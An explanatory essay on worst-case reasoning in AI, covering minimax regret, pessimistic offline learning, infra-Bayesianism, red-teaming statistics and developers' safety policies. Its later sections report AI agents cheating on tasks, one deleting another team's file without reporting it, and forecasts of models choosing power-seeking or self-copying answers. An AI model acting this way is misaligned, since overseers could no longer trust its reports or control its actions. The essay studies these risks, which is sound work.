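Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse that learned to run to the corner still finds its way there skilfully and ignores the cheese. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal.

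In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether minimax regret can prevent goal misgeneralization. The mouse can learn to tell the right goal from the wrong one only in informative mazes, where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which aims for a high average score. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and suppose training finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If the share of training mazes that are informative is at most ε, the theorem proves that the policy could pursue the wrong goal entirely, but not that it will. For example, let ε be 0.01, let 0.5 per cent of training mazes be informative, and let pursuing the wrong goal lower the score by 0.9 in each of them. The mouse's average score then falls by only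 0.0045 in training, but by 0.9 if every maze after release is informative.

Under the second theorem, if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible on every mix of mazes. The policy can see which maze it is in, so a single policy could play every maze perfectly and have no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore on any mix. The corner-seeking mouse doesn't meet the theorem's condition because it has a regret of 0.9 in an informative maze, however rare such mazes are.

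The perfect policy for the mouse minimizes the worst regret and also has the highest average score, so minimax regret and average-score training differ only in which imperfect policies they favor. Minimax regret involves very little value judgment here, because it doesn't require worse results in common mazes to get better results in rare ones. It mainly focuses training on mistakes that barely affect the average score.

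This changes if the mouse can't see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the north door in 99 per cent of mazes, and the mouse scores 1 if it tries the correct door first and 0.5 otherwise. Always trying the north door first gives an average score of 0.995 and a largest regret of 0.5, while tossing a coin gives 0.75 and 0.25. Under minimax regret, the mouse should toss the coin, which lowers its average score by about a quarter. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which allows for the regret that no policy can avoid.

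### Searching for regret

They tested the idea in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Right goal | Wrong goal | Informative mazes | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

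In the third environment, opening a chest uses up a key. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that pursued keys for their own sake did well.

The ordinary method, domain randomization, draws mazes at random from a fixed mix. The other two methods belong to unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm called the adversary chooses the mazes as training goes on. In robust prioritized level replay, the adversary draws random mazes, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret to train on. In ACCEL, the adversary also makes small random changes to the stored mazes and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

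Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible score. The researchers tried two ways to get that score. One uses the highest score the mouse has ever achieved in that maze as an estimate. The other computes the true best score with a route-finding program, which in the keys environment has to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each maze. Developers would rarely have such a program for a realistic task.

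The share of informative mazes in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent. At shares below those in the table, ordinary training produced mice that pursued the wrong goal competently. In the corner environment, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero. But in the keys environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Where chests are scarce, a mouse rarely gets a high score by luck, so its best score so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible score. The adversary therefore underestimated regret in the mazes that mattered most and seldom chose them.

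Milnor objected to minimax regret because adding a new option can change the choice between old ones. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which already covers every possible policy, but it does apply in practice to the estimated version, because the estimate depends on which behaviours the mouse happens to have tried.

Regret-based training also took nearly twice as long per run, but extra time helped ordinary training only a little. In the dish environment, ordinary training eventually overcame the problem when 0.1 per cent of mazes were informative. With fewer informative mazes, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The thresholds also depend on details of the design. The researchers had represented the dish six times in the mouse's input and the cheese only once. When they represented each once, even ordinary training did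 fairly well with a low share of informative mazes.

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the developer has access to informative mazes before release, though the developer doesn't need to be able to recognise them. When training contained no such mazes, the regret-based methods failed too, except for versions of ACCEL whose random changes could move the cheese or alter the number of keys. The second is that the reward is correct in those rare mazes. This is demanding because designers are most likely to have overlooked something in rare situations, as Alice did when she forgot to mention lava to her robot. If the mouse were mistakenly rewarded for reaching a picture of cheese, an adversary searching for regret would repeatedly pick mazes with pictures, and training would reinforce the mistake.

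### When nobody can win the worst maze

It might seem that training for the lowest score would work just as well, since a mouse that ignores the cheese scores badly in informative mazes. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can fail. Consider two mice in three mazes, one of which has its cheese walled off:

| Mouse | Walled-off cheese | Distant cheese | Nearby cheese | Lowest score | Largest regret |
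|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both have a lowest score of 0, so the worst-value rule ranks them equally. Removing the impossible maze only partly helps. If the best possible score in the hardest remaining maze is 0.2, a mouse that scores 0.2 in every maze satisfies the rule, and it may pursue the wrong goal in mazes where a higher score is possible.

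The results were even worse than this suggests when the adversaries selected mazes for low scores instead of high regret. For most training mixes in the corner environment, about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversaries kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes they drew from. The mice rarely got any reward to learn from and failed even in ordinary mazes. A developer could break ties by the average score, but that wouldn't help a mouse trained in mazes where it can't reach the cheese.

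The two kinds of pessimism are mathematically closer than these results suggest. If we subtract the best possible score in each maze from a mouse's score there, the mouse's lowest adjusted score across the mazes is its largest regret with the sign reversed. Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing where to put zero in each environment, much like choosing a reference point for uncertain rewards.

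### Three worst-case rules for one treatment

Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, compare these rules in medicine and social policy. Trial volunteers may differ from the people who later get the treatment, sometimes in ways nobody recorded. Lei and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded traits affected participation, and consider every target population within that limit. They say the worst-value rule is often "ultra-pessimistic" because it is driven by populations in which every policy does badly. They also study a third rule, which maximizes the worst-case gain over a baseline such as existing practice.

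In the following example, the scores measure health, and nobody knows whether the next group of patients will be robust or frail.

| Treatment | If robust | If frail | Lowest score | Worst gain over existing care | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Gentle drug | 45 | 45 | 45 | −15 | 55 |
| Strong drug | 100 | 35 | 35 | −5 | 10 |

The worst-value rule picks the gentle drug, the rule based on gains keeps existing care, and minimax regret picks the strong drug. All three are worst-case rules, so a developer who reports only that a system is "robust to the worst case" has not said which rule it uses, and that choice determines which treatment patients get.

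Facts alone don't settle which of the three is best. The rule based on gains suits a doctor who trusts existing care and wants strong evidence before changing it. Minimax regret treats the loss of a health point as equally serious whether patients are robust or frail, so someone who thinks that 10 points matter far more to frail patients could reasonably prefer the gentle drug. There is no such reason to give the unsolvable maze extra weight, because the mouse's choice there makes no difference.

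### Learning from a fixed record

Some systems can't learn by trial and error before release. A program that recommends treatments, for example, may have to learn only from old hospital records. This is called offline reinforcement learning, and pessimism is one of its main design principles.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why. Picking the option with the highest average result in the records favours options that few people tried and that happened to go well. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it gets worse when a system makes a series of decisions.

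The usual remedy is to choose by a lower confidence bound, the average minus a margin that shrinks as records accumulate. Here the margin is 80 divided by the square root of the number of patients:

| Treatment | Patients | Average result | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 | 70 | 66 | 74 |
| Y | 25 | 80 | 64 | 96 |
| Z | 4 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

The pessimistic rule picks X, which has the best low estimate. A neutral rule picks Y, and an optimistic one picks Z. Optimism is standard for algorithms that can experiment, because trying Z would show how good it is. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an optimistic algorithm limited to a fixed record gets no such information and overrates poorly supported actions.

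Pessimism comes with a simple guarantee. Suppose every true value μ lies within its margin b of the average. The true value of the chosen option is at least its low estimate, which is at least the low estimate of the best option, which is at most 2b below the best option's true value. So

$$\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\text{chosen}} \;\le\; 2\, b_{\text{best}}$$

If the best treatment has 400 patients in the records, the pessimistic rule loses at most 8 points, however little data there is on the others. If it has only 4, the guaranteed limit rises to 80 points. The loss is smaller with the results in the table. The rule picks X, which is worth at least 66, and Z is worth at most 100, so the rule loses at most 34 if Z is the best and nothing if X is.

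Jin and colleagues extend this to a series of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision and subtracts a margin at each step. The total loss is at most twice the sum of the margins for the decisions the best policy would make. They prove that no algorithm can have a much better worst case on problems with a certain linear structure. Earlier guarantees required records that cover every policy well. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any single policy that the records cover well.

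### Optimists with the same worst case

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim that pessimism is the best choice. They studied a single decision and compared rules that add a multiple of the margin to each average, with multiples ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. They judged each rule by its largest regret over all the true values the options might have. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules were all minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor.

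This is because the least-tried option limits how well any rule can do in the worst case. Data from four patients can't show whether Z is the best treatment or the worst, so a rule can be badly wrong whether it picks Z or avoids it. Assuming the worst therefore doesn't improve the worst case here, at least by this standard.

They also proved that no rule comes close to the best in every problem. The pessimistic rule does well when the records contain many cases of a good option. The optimistic rule does well when the records cover the bad options thoroughly but cover the good ones poorly, which seems less common. Suppose the records cover five of ten options well, and every selection of five is equally likely. Pessimism then has the better guarantee in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections, with the five worst options as the possible exception. The case for pessimism is stronger if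 the doctors who produced the records usually chose sensible treatments, which is a belief that other evidence can support or undermine.

Xiao and colleagues did find a standard by which pessimism does best. It divides a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, so a large loss counts for less when the records contain little information about the best option. This makes sense for judging how well an algorithm used its data, but less sense for judging what happened to the patients, who lose just as much when the better treatment was hard to identify.

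Later work has reconciled some of these results. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) describe research in which pessimism is optimal for a wide range of records when how well they cover the best option is held fixed. This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, who didn't hold coverage fixed. Sentenac and colleagues consider a system that starts with old records and keeps learning after release. If it will make only one decision, an optimistic rule may waste it on an option nobody has tried. Over a long period, a pessimistic rule may never discover that a neglected option is better. Their algorithm moves from pessimism towards optimism as it gains experience, and at any point does nearly as well as the better of the two rules.

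Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dropped the penalty for uncertainty. They illustrate the idea with two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and one that doesn't appear in the data. With a large enough penalty, a pessimistic agent always plays the familiar machine. An agent trained for the best average over plausible machines tries the other one and switches back if it pays out less often.

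Suppose there are 100 plays and the agent uses ten of them to test the new machine. If that machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, the agent can expect 90 wins instead of the 50 it would get from the familiar machine. If it pays out 10 per cent of the time, the agent can expect 46. When the two cases are equally likely, testing gains 18 wins on average. But a car that tests an unfamiliar manoeuvre may crash. If the expected harm from testing outweighs 18 wins, staying with the familiar option is better on average, even for an agent with no special aversion to ambiguity.

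Ni and colleagues' full method performed about as well overall as leading pessimistic methods on 33 standard datasets and set new records on seven. It did best where the data came from poor behaviour, or from middling behaviour with moderate coverage. It still needed some protection against overestimated values. The agent practised in simulations that often ran for 64 to 512 steps, which made it rely less on guesses about the distant future. Versions with short simulations failed. The method stops a simulation where its models' predictions differ too much, so it still accounts for uncertainty, but without penalizing it.

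### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The guarantees for mazes and hospital records hold only if the possibilities considered include the true one. An agent in the real world can hardly count on that, since the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complicated. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant for this situation. Its best-known proponent is the researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

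A Bayesian agent's hypotheses assign a probability to everything it might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set H of environments with no probabilities attached to them. The agent does give ordinary probabilities p to the hypotheses themselves, and picks the policy π with the highest average of their worst cases:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_i p_i \, \min_{\mu \in H_i} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[u]$$

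Here μ is an environment and u is the agent's utility.

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of zeros and ones and may bet 1 unit at even odds on each digit. One hypothesis is that every second digit has a 60 per cent chance of being a one, while the others could be anything. Under this hypothesis, the agent does best to bet on a one at every second digit, for an expected gain of 0.2 each time, and skip the rest. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false has no similar guarantee, and might become confident in a pattern that doesn't exist and keep losing.

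The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues for assuming the worst about the open part on the grounds that, without probabilities over the environments, "we might as well go with the maximin policy". This argument is weak by itself, since Nehring showed that someone can lack probabilities and still refuse to act on the worst ones. Proponents have since given a better reason, that the rule lets them prove a guarantee. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and one of them is true, then an agent that cares enough about the distant future will get, in the limit, at least the value guaranteed under that hypothesis. An agent that assumed the best about the open digits would bet on all of them and might lose every time.

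The restriction to "learnable" environments roughly rules out those in which the agent can make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough to avoid it. Proponents treat such traps as a separate problem, so the guarantee offers little help against the disasters that often motivate worst-case reasoning in safety.

The theory also repairs a fault in simpler worst-case rules. With Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn, in which a third of the balls are black and the rest red or yellow, a cautious person switches from "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" on hearing that the ball isn't yellow. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the switch by also keeping track of what each bet would have won if the announcement had been different. Let y be the unknown share of yellow balls. After the announcement, the agent scores the two bets as

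$$\big(\tfrac{2}{3} - y\big) + y = \tfrac{2}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} + y$$

where the last y in each sum stands for the yellow balls, with which both bets would have won. The second score could be as low as one third, so the agent still prefers "red or yellow". In general, a plan that looks best at the start continues to look best as evidence arrives.

Another achievement gives less support to pessimism. The theory can handle problems in which someone accurately predicts the agent's choice and rewards or punishes it accordingly. It treats a wrong prediction as if it would bring infinite utility, so an agent preparing for the worst ignores that possibility. Critics pointed out that an agent preparing for the best would behave the same way if a wrong prediction brought infinite loss. Proponents accept this symmetry and defend pessimism by its guarantee instead.

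### Strokes, meteors and suffering

A natural objection is that the worst case is always dreadful. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their day around that possibility. Proponents reply that the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and that it can learn a hypothesis that puts a low limit on the chance of a stroke.

Hypotheses on which the agent is doomed whatever it does don't affect its choice of policy either. Suppose the agent gives 95 per cent probability to a normal world, in which policy π is worth V(π), and 5 per cent to a world where anything might happen, and where the worst case is a fatal meteor strike worth 0. The total is 0.95 × V(π) + 0.05 × 0, and the second term is the same for every policy. The unsolvable mazes ruined training because the adversary took a minimum across all the mazes, whereas in an average over hypotheses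 they would have cancelled out when policies were compared.

The reply depends on having that 5 per cent. If the agent had no probability estimate for the meteor, it would plan for the strike and might spend its time saying goodbye. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on which doubts the designer expresses as probabilities and which as open sets, and the theory leaves that choice to the designer.

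A more troubling objection is that in a version of the theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can act only as if no event had negative value. It could prefer a happy life to no life, but it couldn't treat creating a suffering person as worse than creating nobody. The critical essay *infra bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the same result follows from infra-Bayesianism more generally, given some reasonable extra assumptions, and describes it as a significant flaw. If that is right, a designer who adopts the rule for its guarantees and accepts those assumptions also rules out a moral view that most people hold.

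## Red-teaming: judging a system by the worst behaviour found

A developer can train a system for its worst inputs, groups or environments and still not know how badly the finished system might behave. Red-teaming is one way to estimate its worst behaviour before release. A red team can't try every input, so the estimate depends on how long and how well the team searches.

### What a clean test shows

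Suppose each try has the same probability p of producing some harmful behaviour, and that tries are independent. A single try misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Probability per try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
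| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A red team that tries 10,000 prompts will probably miss a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Users would then encounter it about ten times in their first million requests. In general, n tries will miss a behaviour with a probability of 3/n about 5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 tries without a failure, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is therefore still just plausible, and would mean 300 failures in a million uses.

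Comparing systems by the worst behaviour found is hard because a system that testers examined for a week can look safer than one they examined for a year. Developers also keep improving their search methods. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

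The formula also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs public contests in which people try to break the safeguards of AI models. The November 2026 contest drew 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8 per cent of them. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded. If everyone had had a 2.8 per cent chance with each message, about half of those who sent 25 messages would have succeeded. So either most participants gave up very quickly or they were much worse at it than the successful quarter. If a developer hires ten testers, the result may depend more on their skill than on the model.

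### Existence, rate and severity

A test can show that a failure exists, how often it occurs or how much harm it does. News reports often fail to distinguish these. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 and found that all five had cheated. This finding shows that such models sometimes cheat, but a model that cheats once in a thousand runs would also be counted if the test were long enough.

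The rate of a behaviour is more informative than the fact that it occurred, although the rate depends on what the tester counts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of passes, or 15.4 per cent of runs. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs, and another in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Stricter instructions cut Kouremetis's measure of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a report of only whether each model cheated would not show any improvement in those eight.

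Severity is harder to measure. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, published on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to grade the harm in each. The model graded 40.7 per cent of the 3,607 incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4 per cent as doing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a clumsy edit. The collection also doesn't count the times an agent did its job properly, so a developer can't use the 3.4 per cent to work out how often an agent will do such serious harm.

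### A tracker that counts runs

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

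A worst-case report would hide most of this difference. At a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that does 100 similar tasks has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once, and one that does 1,000 will almost certainly cheat. The report would soon list both models as having cheated, although one cheats nearly 80 times as often. The rate is far more useful than the worst case to a company choosing between them.

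But an average over scenarios can hide information too. A model could score 0.8 per cent by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and anyone whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know. Weighting all 25 scenarios equally is also a choice, since users are unlikely to meet them equally often.

The score also counts every cheat equally. In an example from Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A harmless shortcut would raise the score by just as much. The model with the lower rate could therefore do more harm overall, but only if its typical cheat were about 80 times as harmful as the other model's. Cawley (2026) takes the view, in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that cheating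 on small tasks is a sign of worse trouble where more is at stake, which would make the score more worrying. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about other settings and would have to be tested there.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Ideally, a developer would know how often a failure will happen before it first occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a way to estimate this rate from small tests. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. In the paper, a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that any one attempt gets a harmful answer. Developers can measure it even for a prompt that seems safe, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives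 a particular harmful answer.

The forecast takes three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test, of perhaps 1,000 prompts.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest scores tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
3. Fit the line and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

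Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The straight line then amounts to

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

where the test results determine C and k. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and that one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase. That makes it about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore get a harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced none.

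Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets a single reply. This is the search formula with a different probability for each prompt:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of a million prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will.

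They tested the method on machine-written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, including forecasts from only 100 prompts, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, was off by a factor of about 250.

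The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one errs towards caution. Jones and colleagues treat this bias as a fault to correct, even though they consider low forecasts more dangerous than high ones because low forecasts give developers false confidence. It would be reasonable to correct the bias and then add an explicit safety margin, since otherwise the margin is whatever the curve fitting happens to produce.

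In a second set of tests, they forecast how often a model would choose an answer that gained it power, kept it running or copied it elsewhere, under various instructions a business might give it. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently on a real task.

The forecasting method assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test. This is plausible for ordinary users, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The largest tests also involved hundreds of thousands of prompts, while popular systems handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues compare their approach with searching directly for failures. Such a search can find behaviour too rare to matter, and can miss common failures by looking in the wrong place. Developers should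 probably rely more on the forecast if they are worried about accidents, and more on the search if they are worried about determined attackers.

### Making a model as dangerous as possible

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. Safeguards matter less for such models because users can train them away. So before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, the fields where misuse worried them most, and tested the result.

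OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out an absolute question and a marginal one. The absolute question is whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The marginal question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, which depends on what is already available. The modified model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below High. Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, though another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

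Testing the worst version makes sense here without any special aversion to risk, because somebody who wants a dangerous version can make one, and OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI had the burden of proof and had to look for the danger itself. Its skill at training models makes the reassuring result more credible, but the result still came from a search, and someone may later find a better way to train the same model. Few attackers have OpenAI's resources, though, so the test may overstate what most of them could do.

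Each standard helps to cover a weakness in the other. A fixed limit could block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, while a marginal comparison could let danger grow in small steps. If every new open model is 5 per cent more capable than the best existing one, each can pass as a slight increase, but capability more than doubles after 15 releases.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody has confirmed

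In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. These protections include the classifiers that screen for weapons questions and stronger security against theft of the model. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the higher level if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. To use the lower level, Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough, as it had done with the previous model.

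Anthropic gave two reasons for using the protections early. Models were improving so fast that a model would probably need them soon, and early use would let the company test and refine them first. These reasons would also appeal to someone who wanted only the best expected result. The company conceded that the protections might sometimes block legitimate requests, and it kept the option of removing them if Claude Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

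*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, committed Anthropic to safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe "below acceptable levels", which is an absolute standard. But the ASL-3 protections used a marginal standard, as they were aimed at help with weapons beyond what was possible without large language models. That baseline is stricter than the one for gpt-oss, because help that a rival's chatbot already gives would still count as added danger.

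Critics objected when Anthropic announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 protections, the next level up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although the company had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, outsiders can hardly check whether a company has ruled out the need for a level of protection that it hasn't publicly defined.

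By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" and found that such uncertainty was becoming normal. It said that it had taken precautions in these cases, but that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

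### The frameworks in 2026

The company then changed its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current in December 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers of the most capable models make a "strong argument" that using or stealing these models will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The burden of proof stays with developers, but a strong argument is less than proof, and "more likely" requires a baseline. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the policy suggests using a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents danger from growing unnoticed in small steps.

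Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations whatever its competitors do, because it says the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is about expected consequences and could be wrong, but it can be disputed. Under the policy, the benefits of the company's models should also exceed their drawbacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend) is low, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. A worst-case rule would not take these probabilities and averages into account.

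Precaution still plays a part, however. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it said this conclusion was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model and the declaration was about where research is heading. A forecast can justify acting early without any assumption that the worst will happen.

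OpenAI's policy also uses absolute thresholds. In September 2026 it concluded that its model Astra had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, having earlier said only that it might. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This definition applies whether or not other tools can do the same. The finding led to stronger safeguards for release rather than a ban. Safeguards of this kind can require a lot of extra computing. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the increase for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

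OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also carry the burden of proof during training. They would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company admits it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

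### How much a developer should have to show

The case for making developers rule out a danger rests largely on incentives. Developers know the most about their models and profit from releasing them. If outsiders had to prove a model dangerous, its developer could make that harder by testing and publishing little. Waiting for proof is also risky when the proof might come from an attack, or when a released model can't be recalled.

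If the standard is taken literally, though, no test can meet it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need to run about three billion representative prompts without seeing it. Once models are good enough to pass the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, "we cannot rule it out" will be true of nearly all of them, and the standard will no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

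It also leaves out the cost of precaution. Suppose safeguards cost 10 million dollars and would prevent 1 billion dollars of expected harm if the model has a certain capability. They are worth adding if the probability of the capability is above 1 per cent. A delay that costs 500 million dollars and prevents the same harm is worth it only above 50 per cent. A developer that puts the probability at 5 per cent can't rule out the capability, but should add the safeguards and skip the delay unless it has a reason to give the worst case extra weight. Anthropic's decisions roughly fit this pattern. It adopted ASL-3 protections on a mere possibility and found the cost reasonable, then gave up its unilateral promise when it judged that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels.

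Searching for the worst case also protects people only where the safeguards are running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Testers could have attacked the classifiers for any number of hours without discovering this.

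## Reasons for assuming the worst in alignment research

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can't red-team such a system, so they have to make assumptions about its behavior, and they often assume it will behave as badly as it could. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, lists several reasons for doing this and argues that people often confuse them. The confusion matters because the reasons support different conclusions.

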